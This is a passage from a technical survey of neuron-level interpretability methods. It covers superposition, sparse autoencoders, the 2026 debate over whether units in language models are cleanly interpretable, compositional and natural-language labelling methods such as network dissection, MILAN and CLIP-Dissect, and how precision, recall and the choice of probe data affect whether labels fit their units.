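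Some of that gain may come from size alone. A single unit's mask covers only 0.5% of positions, which caps its score for any common concept, while a combination of masks can cover more. A combination can also match a whole object by joining units that each clearly match a part. If one unit matches dogs' heads and another matches dogs' legs, the two together will outline a dog better than either alone, but "head" and "leg" will still be good labels for the individual units. Fong and Vedaldi also trained the combination's weights themselves, so a high score shows that the layer contains the information, but later layers may not combine it in the same way.

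Polysemantic units are a more direct problem for single labels. In the best-known example, one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Network dissection would give this unit whichever label had the higher IoU and omit the other. Language models have polysemantic units too. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) split each unit's activations into groups with different meanings and describe each group separately. They report multiple meanings that a single description had missed, and their descriptions correlated better with the activations.

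Superposition is the most influential explanation of why such units exist. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so two units can represent only two concepts without interference. But if the concepts rarely occur together, two units can represent three with some interference. Suppose the units can take negative values, and the values (1, 0) represent concept A, (−0.5, 0.87) represent B and (−0.5, −0.87) represent C. These three directions are 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads each concept by multiplying each unit's value by the corresponding number in that concept's pair and adding the products.

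| Concepts present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When only one concept is present, replacing the negative readings with zero recovers it exactly. When A and B occur together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The network can represent an extra concept this way, but its readings are wrong when concepts occur together. Unit 1's value changes with all three concepts, so no single label describes it. Larger spaces allow many more extra concepts relative to the errors, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows far faster than the number of units. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, superposition can arise in training when the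 useful concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, including concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the units' axes. The rotated AlexNet layer would be an example if each original unit stood for one concept, because the layer would have as many units as concepts but every new unit would mix many of them.

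Researchers who accepted superposition turned to sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of directions from a long list, using only a few of them for any one input:

$$a \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a candidate concept, and $f_i$ is its strength. As *Methodological disaster zone* explains, the SAE is trained without concept labels. Researchers interpret the directions afterwards, as they would interpret units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car unit. The SAEs found curve detectors that filled gaps among the known curve units, and split some polysemantic units into simpler components. This is stronger evidence for combinations of units than Net2Vec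 provides, because no labels guided the search.

Arora and colleagues point out that an SAE's sum of learned directions only approximates the original activations, leaving an error that nobody can interpret, and that the directions can be polysemantic too.

### Clearer units than expected

Several studies published in 2026 argue that the field gave up on single units too early. Most concern language models, whose units researchers usually call neurons. Some of their evidence is about what makes a unit fire, which network dissection also measures. The rest is about how a unit's firing affects later layers and the output.

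Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire worked on the InceptionV1 studies that made polysemantic units famous, but withdrew the standard reading of those units in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata now argues that the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports. In another example from the same network, a car detector feeds into a set of dog units. This had seemed to show superposition, as if the network were storing "car" among the dog units. Cammarata now says that no later unit picks up that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that would show superposition.

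The essay argues that InceptionV1's architecture is the reason almost no units in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata judges 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret after design changes that kept the network's size and training data the same. In smaller versions, units covered broader concepts, such as one unit for many kinds of car, rather than starting to combine unrelated things as superposition would predict.

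If the V-shape account is correct, the unit has a single meaning, but network dissection would still mislabel it because Broden has labels for cats and cars but none for that shape. The account therefore supports studying single units but casts doubt on using a fixed list of object names. It also does not explain the missing curve detectors, because a combination of units can represent a concept that no single unit represents, even when each unit has a single meaning.

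Units in language models like Qwen3-32B, an open model, can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata treats the two signs, or "poles", separately. Based on preliminary audits of that model, the essay roughly estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier estimates of interpretability were far lower. In a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median unit scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure.

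Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a unit that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job that grew, but a method that matches units to a list of concepts would count the letter pattern and the phrase about home repairs separately. The percentage also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. A unit for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so an audit that includes weak responses finds more jobs. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and advises against relying on the exact figure. The figure is also not comparable with the share of units that pass network dissection's threshold, which requires overlap with a label fixed in advance.

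Some researchers were unpersuaded. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but thought it changed little overall. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's, since someone could name most of a model's parts and still not know how they work together.

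*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion study, tested units more systematically in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on units and wrote a short description of each. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

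These results are evidence of how well the descriptions match the units. They are better evidence than a list of top examples because predictions based on the descriptions can be tested and found wrong. But random text is an easy comparison. The description "place names" could separate passages about Colorado from random ones almost perfectly, even if the unit responded only to Colorado.

The result also depends on which texts the researchers examined. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation's value comes from its use in unfamiliar situations, and lists kinds of text on which the Goodfire findings should be tested, including nonsense, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The post reports no measurements, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but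 doesn't show that the descriptions would fail on such text. Image studies have the same gap, since a unit that seems to detect only trees on Broden might respond to something else in X-rays or drawings.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) took single units in open models that seemed to respond to harmful text and used them as detectors without further training. The units generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Like the Net2Vec result, this is what we would expect if one unit captures part of a concept and several together capture more of it. However, "harmful" is a broad category that people devised for their own purposes, and training may not produce a single unit for it. The same units steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained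 methods did, which is evidence about the units' role in producing that behaviour.

### What a unit does when it fires

A unit in a transformer can respond to unrelated inputs and still make the same contribution to later layers, because its outgoing weights are fixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied these contributions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of what activates the unit does not mention that name.

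This unit is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has one simple function. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, units contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a unit's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The 1% figure is compatible with studies that find many meanings among a unit's inputs, because it measures what units contribute. It also doesn't justify labeling units by their inputs, since a method that looks only at inputs could label the "John" unit uninterpretable, or name it after whichever topic was more common in the probe data.

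Arora and colleagues looked for the units behind particular answers. They used incomplete sentences in which the next verb must agree with its subject, such as "The parents", which calls for "are" and not "is". For each type of sentence, they ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, using 300 pairs of sentences, and tested the top-ranked units on 40 new pairs. In the test, they kept those units active and set all the others to their average activations. With $m$ as the model's preference for the correct verb, the score is

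$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model, $C$ keeps only the chosen units active, and $\varnothing$ sets every unit to its average. If the preference is 5 in the whole model, 0 with every unit at its average and 4.5 with the chosen units, the faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also reversed the test by removing the chosen units, which should destroy the preference.

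About 200 units, out of roughly 459,000 of this kind in the model, gave near-perfect results on both tests. An equally good set of SAE directions was no smaller. SAEs had done better in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the feed-forward part's outputs, which add up the units' contributions. No non-linear function acts on those outputs one by one, so their axes have no special status. Using the units themselves gave sets about 100 times smaller than using the outputs. As in the rotation test, the axes that the non-linear function acts on individually did much better than axes without that status, but these tests measured effect on the output instead of overlap with labels.

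The researchers also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 units. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single unit changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

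These are causal results, which overlap scores cannot provide. But the researchers picked the 23 units by hand from a larger set, and some units' descriptions only loosely fit their roles. One unit in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Someone with only these labels would have trouble predicting what the units do in this question.

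Tigges and colleagues therefore grouped each unit's activations into "modes" according to which other units cause them and which later units use them. Most units had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, although the researchers accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic. To test whether the descriptions captured a unit's role, they ablated the unit and then put back activations that a model had simulated from the description alone. This undid 73% of the most damage that such a repair could undo.

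Strong activations mattered most in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model that divides many of its units into groups called experts and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by only 2.9%. Most of a unit's influence came from activations in the top 3% or the bottom 3% of its range. This somewhat supports network dissection's focus on strong activations, though the method's 0.5% cutoff would leave out most of that top 3% and all of the strong negative activations. These results don't show whether image networks follow the same pattern.

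inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, 17 of them without experts. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many units a model had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of units grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number that the model needed still rose.

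| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The gap between 286,000 units and the 200 in the verb experiment exists partly because the studies tried to preserve different things. Arora and colleagues preserved one choice between two verb forms in sentences built from templates, and set the other units to their average values. The 23-model study preserved the model's predictions for ordinary text, and set the other units to zero. Neither number shows whether a given unit has a clear meaning, but the larger one suggests that a full account of how a big model predicts one word would be very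 long, even if every unit had an accurate label.

According to the study, the Goodfire figures may also be limited in scope, because Tigges and colleagues left untouched the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is active for every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active units under the Goodfire rule instead of 7.8%, or 12% if one ranks all the units together.

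inneratom-ai also found that the experts' units in two other mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. This held only for the tokens that the router had sent them. When it grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the units looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from how the inputs were sorted. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the incoming token.

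## Labels longer than one word

Network dissection gives each unit one name from a fixed list, even if the unit responds to two things or to something not on the list. Later methods still match activations to concepts that people can name, but their labels can be logical formulas, sentences or weighted lists.

### Formulas built from concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) combines Broden's concepts into formulas with AND, OR and NOT. The formula "water OR river" covers every pixel with either label, and "water AND NOT blue" covers the water pixels that lack the label "blue". A formula's score is its IoU with the unit's mask, as for a single concept.

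They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. For unit 483, they report the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The invented pixel counts below show how such a formula can be chosen. The unit's mask has 50,000 pixels, and no pixel is labeled both "water" and "river".

| Formula | Pixels it covers | Overlap with the mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
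| blue | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 1,046,000 | 0.004 |
| water | 400,000 | 25,000 | 425,000 | 0.059 |
| river | 150,000 | 12,000 | 188,000 | 0.064 |
| water OR river | 550,000 | 37,000 | 563,000 | 0.066 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 200,000 | 34,000 | 216,000 | 0.157 |

The unit rarely fires on blue pixels, so "blue" scores very low by itself. Excluding blue pixels raises the formula's score because it removes 350,000 pixels, only 3,000 of which lie in the mask.

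Trying every formula would take too long. With 1,105 concepts, three ways of joining them (AND, OR, AND NOT) and at most three concepts per formula, there are about 12 billion. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of the ten to every other concept in every permitted way, and score the results.
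3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat step 2 until they reach the maximum length.

Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. It can find the formula for unit 483 only if "water" or "river" is among the ten best single concepts.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often beam search misses the best formula. Their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the score that any extension of a formula could reach, and discards the formula if another is already certain to score higher. The formula left at the end must therefore be the best one. Beam search with five candidates returned a different formula for 9% of the units in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. The loss in score was small. For the affected ResNet units, the average score was 0.073 with beam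 search and 0.077 with the best formulas.

Formulas that cover the same pixels can suggest different things about a unit. One beam-search result was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. Broden has no picture of a ball pit in a dining room, so the data cannot support that reading. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" covers exactly the same pixels without suggesting that the unit ignores any ball pits.

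### What extra length adds

The average IoU in Mu and Andreas's network rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and barely increased with longer formulas. Some longer labels are clearly better. Network dissection labeled unit 106 a "bullring" detector, with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts reached 0.12. A formula of ten, which included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places but excluded football fields, reached 0.17.

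Mu and Andreas also read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. For some of the meaningful units, the formula did not name the common theme. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit for vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so someone still has to look at the pictures to identify the theme.

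A rise in IoU is weak evidence that a longer formula is more informative. The formulas of up to ten concepts include all the shorter ones, so the best available score can never fall as the limit rises. It also takes little to raise it. Suppose a formula has overlap $I$ and union $U$, and OR adds a concept with $i$ new pixels inside the mask and $e$ outside it. The score improves whenever

$$\frac{I+i}{U+e} > \frac{I}{U}, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad \frac{i}{e} > \frac{I}{U}$$

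When the score is 0.06, adding a concept raises it if the unit fires on more than 6 of the concept's pixels for every 100 on which it doesn't fire. Even at that threshold, the unit fires on the concept at about eleven times its average rate of 0.5%, so the addition may carry some information. If the concept appears in only a few images, though, the match could easily be luck. La Rosa and Gilpin note that without a limit on length, the maximum score would converge to 1. With a finite list of concepts, it would stop short of 1, because no formula can separate two pixels with identical labels.

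Longer formulas also make units look more distinct. Only 42% of single-concept labels were unique to one unit, compared with 97% of labels with up to three concepts. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of specialisation, but with billions of formulas available, even two units that behave almost identically would rarely receive the same one.

Mu and Andreas tested one formula by editing an image as well as by measuring overlap. The formula, "water that is not blue", describes a unit that contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the network's prediction changed to "grotto". The formula helped them find a real weakness, but recolouring a picture changes the input to every unit, and several other networks made the same mistake. The cause may therefore be a bias in the training photographs that affects many units.

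### Weaker activations

These formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar values. For each range, they marked the pixels where the activation fell within it and searched for the best formula of up to three concepts. They used a quick estimate of each formula's highest possible score to decide which scores to compute exactly. This cut the time for one search from over an hour per unit to less than two minutes.

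In a ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.27 for the weakest range and 0.09 for the strongest, but the weakest activations were the least informative. Labels for the weakest range were mostly combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recurred across many units. Untrained networks received such labels in every range, so La Rosa and colleagues treat them as defaults that the search returns when activations are random. They found defaults in 93% of the weakest ranges, 37% of the second-weakest and about 1% of the middle ones.

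The scores are high because the regions are large. In the weakest range, an average of 54% of the mask lay on the label, and the mask covered 34% of the labelled pixels. A unit that fired at random on 34% of all pixels would do just as well, with an IoU of 0.26, against a label that covers 54% of all pixels.

The middle and upper activation ranges are more useful. Weaker activations often covered general concepts or an object's surroundings, while stronger ones covered the object itself. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation strengths.

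La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five activation ranges and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated things, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found among the strongest activations. They warn that these judgements are subjective. Much of the increase may also come from checking five labels per unit instead of one. If each range had an independent 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 84% of units would have at least one such range.

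### Masks without human labels

Finding formulas requires images in which a person or a model has marked where each concept appears. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model that could mark only the concepts in its training data. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses one that accepts any list of words. The user writes the list in separate groups, such as objects, parts and colours, and the model assigns each pixel to the most likely concept in each group. The search for formulas then runs on five activation ranges. If a concept seems to be missing, the user can add it and repeat the process.

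On a scene classifier, formulas based on a segmentation model's masks reached an average IoU of 0.079 for the strongest activations, compared with 0.070 for formulas based on human labels. Each version was scored against its own masks, so the higher score is not evidence that the machine-made masks are more accurate. For these activations, the two versions shared only 56% of their concepts. Some disagreements were trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player", but the segmentation model also mistook vertical tanks for arcade machines.

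The advantage is clearer for networks with specialised tasks. La Rosa and Gilpin tested a bird-species classifier, for which they had no suitable human masks. When they used labelled photographs of ordinary scenes instead, one unit matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328. The overlap may be real, but it reveals little about how the unit responds to birds.

A hundred participants rated how relevant the concepts were to the classifier's task, from 1 to 5. The open-vocabulary formulas averaged 4.30, those from a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary 2.59, and those from ordinary scenes 1.51. The fixed vocabulary scored higher on whether its concepts appeared in the highlighted regions, at 3.83 against 3.32. Its label was often "bird", which is almost always correct in this dataset but does not help tell species apart.

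The user's list still matters because every pixel must receive a concept from each group. If "shop window" is missing from the list, pixels showing one get whichever listed concept seems closest. Visual patterns are harder to add than objects because current segmentation models handle patterns poorly.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

Some units respond to patterns that a formula cannot easily express. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. The formula "grass AND animal" would match only pixels that are both grass and animal. The paper's method, MILAN, describes a unit with a phrase instead of a formula.

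MILAN represents a unit by its exemplar set $E$, the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted. To train it, the researchers showed such sets for about 20,000 units from seven networks to crowd workers, who described what the regions had in common. Three people described each unit, which gave 60,000 descriptions. From these, one model learned to estimate $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe the regions with phrase $d$. Another learned $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use the phrase for any unit. MILAN chooses the phrase with the highest value of

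$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the pointwise mutual information, which is high when a phrase is much more likely for these regions than for units in general. It favours specific phrases over vague ones, but it also penalises common words like "the", which makes the wording awkward. Hernandez and colleagues therefore set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and considered only phrases that the first model already found likely. With invented probabilities, the effect looks like this:

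| Phrase | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Score with $\lambda = 0$ | Score with $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.10 | 0.02 | −2.30 | −1.52 |
| grass near animals | 0.04 | 0.0001 | −3.22 | −1.38 |

An ordinary captioning model, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, would choose "animals". The correction is enough to make the more specific phrase win.

MILAN depends on the descriptions it was trained on and can fail on unfamiliar material. It gave the description "noodle dishes" to a unit whose images included brass instruments, and "athletes" to a unit for crowds.

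Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided collecting any descriptions of units. They used CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to images and texts that belong together. The method has three steps:

1. For every probe image $x_i$ and every word $t_j$ in a chosen vocabulary, multiply the two embeddings to get their similarity, $P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$.
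2. Run the tested network on the same images and average each unit's activation map, so that unit $k$ has a vector $q_k$ with one number per image.
3. Label the unit with the word whose similarities to the images best match $q_k$.

The third step needs a measure of how well the two vectors match, and the choice matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct label is known. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two vectors, found the correct class for 15.9% of units. They suggest that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, found 95.0%:

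$$\mathrm{sim}(t, k) = \sum_i \log\bigl[1 + b_i\,(p(t \mid x_i) - 1)\bigr] - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $i$, and $b_i$ is the degree to which the image counts as one of the unit's top images. The value of $b_i$ falls from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest, which add nothing to the sum. If $b_i$ were 1, a single top image without the concept could rule out the word, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With $b_i = 0.97$, an image can lower the sum by at most about 3.5 ($\log 0.03 \approx -3.5$), so a good label can still score well when a few top images lack the concept. The last term again penalises words that would fit many units.

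CLIP links images to words, so the photographs need no labels and the vocabulary can be any list. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words. Their method labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in less than four minutes, compared with more than four hours for network dissection. Replacing CLIP with a model that matches sounds to text makes an audio version possible.

The method discards the position of the activations because it averages each unit's map and compares the result with CLIP's output for the whole image. It can therefore confuse an object with something that usually appears beside it. It also cannot recognise concepts that CLIP handles badly, such as specialised astronomical ones.

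CLIP-Dissect can name a concept that is missing from the photographs. Using images that contained no dogs, it found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units in the output layer. Every breed would have an IoU of zero on these images. For a hidden unit whose correct label is unknown, however, such a label would be a guess about images that nobody had shown to the network.

CLIP-Dissect still selects labels from a list. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, removed the list by having existing models write the description. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, first adds close-up crops of the regions that activate a unit to the probe images. A captioning model describes the top-activating images and crops, and GPT-3.5 writes five candidate descriptions of what most of the captions have in common. An image generator then produces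 ten new pictures for each candidate. The method runs these pictures through the tested network and ranks the candidates by how strongly their pictures activate the unit and how closely those pictures resemble the original top-activating images.

The generated pictures can expose a coincidence in the probe data. If a unit's top images all show sharks in blue water, pictures of blue water without sharks can help show whether the unit responds to the sharks or the water. But the method only picks the best of five candidate labels, and all five could be poor if the captions missed the relevant detail.

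### Weighted lists of concepts

MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect all describe the images that activate a unit most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) examined how much of a unit's effect those images account for. They ablated the units of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the change in accuracy and loss on each ImageNet validation image. On average, a unit's top 100 images accounted for 1.5% of the total change, the top tenth of images for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

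Each of the top 100 images still had more than seven times the average effect. The total also counts helpful and harmful changes alike, which lets many tiny effects add up to a large share. The result nevertheless differs from that for the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where most of a unit's influence came from the extremes of its range. The two studies measured influence differently, so the difference may not be due to the networks alone.

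To cover the whole range, Oikarinen and Weng predict a unit's average activation on an image as a weighted sum:

$$s(x) = w_1\,p(c_1 \mid x) + w_2\,p(c_2 \mid x) + \dots + w_u\,p(c_u \mid x), \qquad u \le 10$$

Each $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c$ appears in the image. It can come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that scores each concept separately and so can detect several in one image. The method first fits weights for all the concepts at once, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a shorter list one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and keeps the one that improves the prediction most, stopping when the gain becomes too small. The researchers fit the weights on 70% of the images and reserved 20% for testing, to guard against labels that fit by luck.

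The list for one ResNet-50 unit begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If a photograph certainly contains skis and a sled, these terms add up to a predicted activation of 4.57. The unit also responds more weakly to dog-like animals, which its top images would not show.

A weighted sum cannot express every condition that a formula can. For water that is not blue, the sum could have a positive weight for "water" and a negative one for "blue". But a blue boat on grey water would then lower the predicted response, because the sum does not include which object is blue.

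### What each method needs

Evaluations such as *CoSy* (2024) compare how accurate the methods' labels are. The methods also differ in what they require and how much of a unit's behaviour they try to describe.

| Method | Human labels needed | Activations it explains | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection (2017) | Concepts marked in the probe images | Top 0.5% of positions | One concept from a fixed list |
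| Compositional explanations | Same | Top 0.5% of positions | Formulas from a fixed list |
| Clustered explanations | Same | Five ranges of non-zero activations | Formulas from a fixed list |
| Open-vocabulary explanations | None for the probe images | Five ranges | Formulas from the user's list |
| MILAN | Descriptions of about 20,000 units, for training | Top 15 images | Free text |
| CLIP-Dissect | None for the probe images | Top 100 images | One entry from any list |
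| Describe-and-Dissect | None for the probe images | Top images and crops | Free text |
| Linear explanations | Image labels, or none with SigLIP | All images | Up to ten weighted concepts |

The methods that allow free text examine the fewest activations. "None" also leaves out some human work, since models such as CLIP learned from pictures with text that people wrote. These models' mistakes can carry over into the labels.

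A larger vocabulary makes it more likely that a label exists for what the unit detects, but also that a wrong label fits by chance. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how much probe data this requires. In the simplest case, the score is the share of inputs on which a unit and a concept agree, meaning that both are present or both absent. With a list of $|C|$ candidates, every measured score is within $r$ of its true value with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of independent inputs is at least

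$$n = \frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2r^2}$$

For $r = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a list of 1,105 concepts needs about 2,100 inputs, 20,000 words need 2,700, and 12 billion formulas need 5,400. The number of inputs needed therefore grows much more slowly than the number of candidates.

Rare concepts are a bigger problem. For IoU, only the inputs where the unit fires or the concept is present count towards $n$. If the unit fires on five inputs in a thousand and the concept appears in one, at most six in a thousand count. Reaching 5,400 would then take at least 900,000 inputs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, so a few hundred pictures do not meet this requirement even if they contain millions of pixels.

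## Whether a label is true of its unit

A label such as "dog" implies that the unit will fire on new inputs that contain a dog and won't fire on those that don't. Researchers can test both predictions by recording the unit's activations on new inputs. This test doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the unit.

### Precision and recall

A label's precision is the share of inputs with the concept on which the unit fires. Its recall is the share of the unit's firings in which the concept is present. Suppose researchers test a unit on 10,000 photographs, of which 200 show dogs, 100 show cats and 3,000 show animals of any kind. No photograph shows both a dog and a cat. The unit fires on 300 photographs: 190 with dogs, 80 with cats, 20 with other animals and 10 with no animal.

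| Label | Photographs with the concept | Unit also fires | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 200 | 190 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| cat | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| dog or cat | 300 | 270 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| animal | 3,000 | 290 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Precision alone favours "dog", which leaves out the cats, while recall alone favours "animal", even though the unit does not respond to nine out of ten animals. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both are high. It ranks labels in the same order as IoU because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1).

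Some researchers swap the terms "precision" and "recall" because they treat the unit as a predictor of the concept. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues required their units to have a "precision" above 75%, which is recall in the sense used here.

### Labels based on the strongest responses

In many evaluations, people see the inputs that activate a unit most and judge whether the label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall. The label "animal" in the example above would easily pass such a test. The 2017 check of network dissection's labels has the same limitation, since raters saw only each unit's top 15 images.

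In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked at the rest of the activation range. They recorded the activations of 5,210 AlexNet units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. For each unit, they searched for the class and activation threshold that gave the largest gap between the hit rate (the share of the class's images above the threshold) and the false-alarm rate (the share of all other images above it). Even the most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both.

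As with the imagined tree unit, even a small false-alarm rate can undermine a label. A unit with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would fire on 576 of a class's 720 photographs and on about 36,000 others, though its top 60 images could still all belong to the class.

The AlexNet result is partly due to the choice of concepts. The only candidates were ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a perfect dog unit would have a high false-alarm rate for any one breed. However, Gale and colleagues also found poor hit rates and many false alarms in a few units of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that network dissection had named as object detectors. They conclude that such networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers. The two findings are compatible, because Gale and colleagues use "detector" in a much stricter sense than an IoU above 0.04.

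### Different data, different labels

A unit's top inputs also depend on which inputs the researchers chose to test. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied units in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

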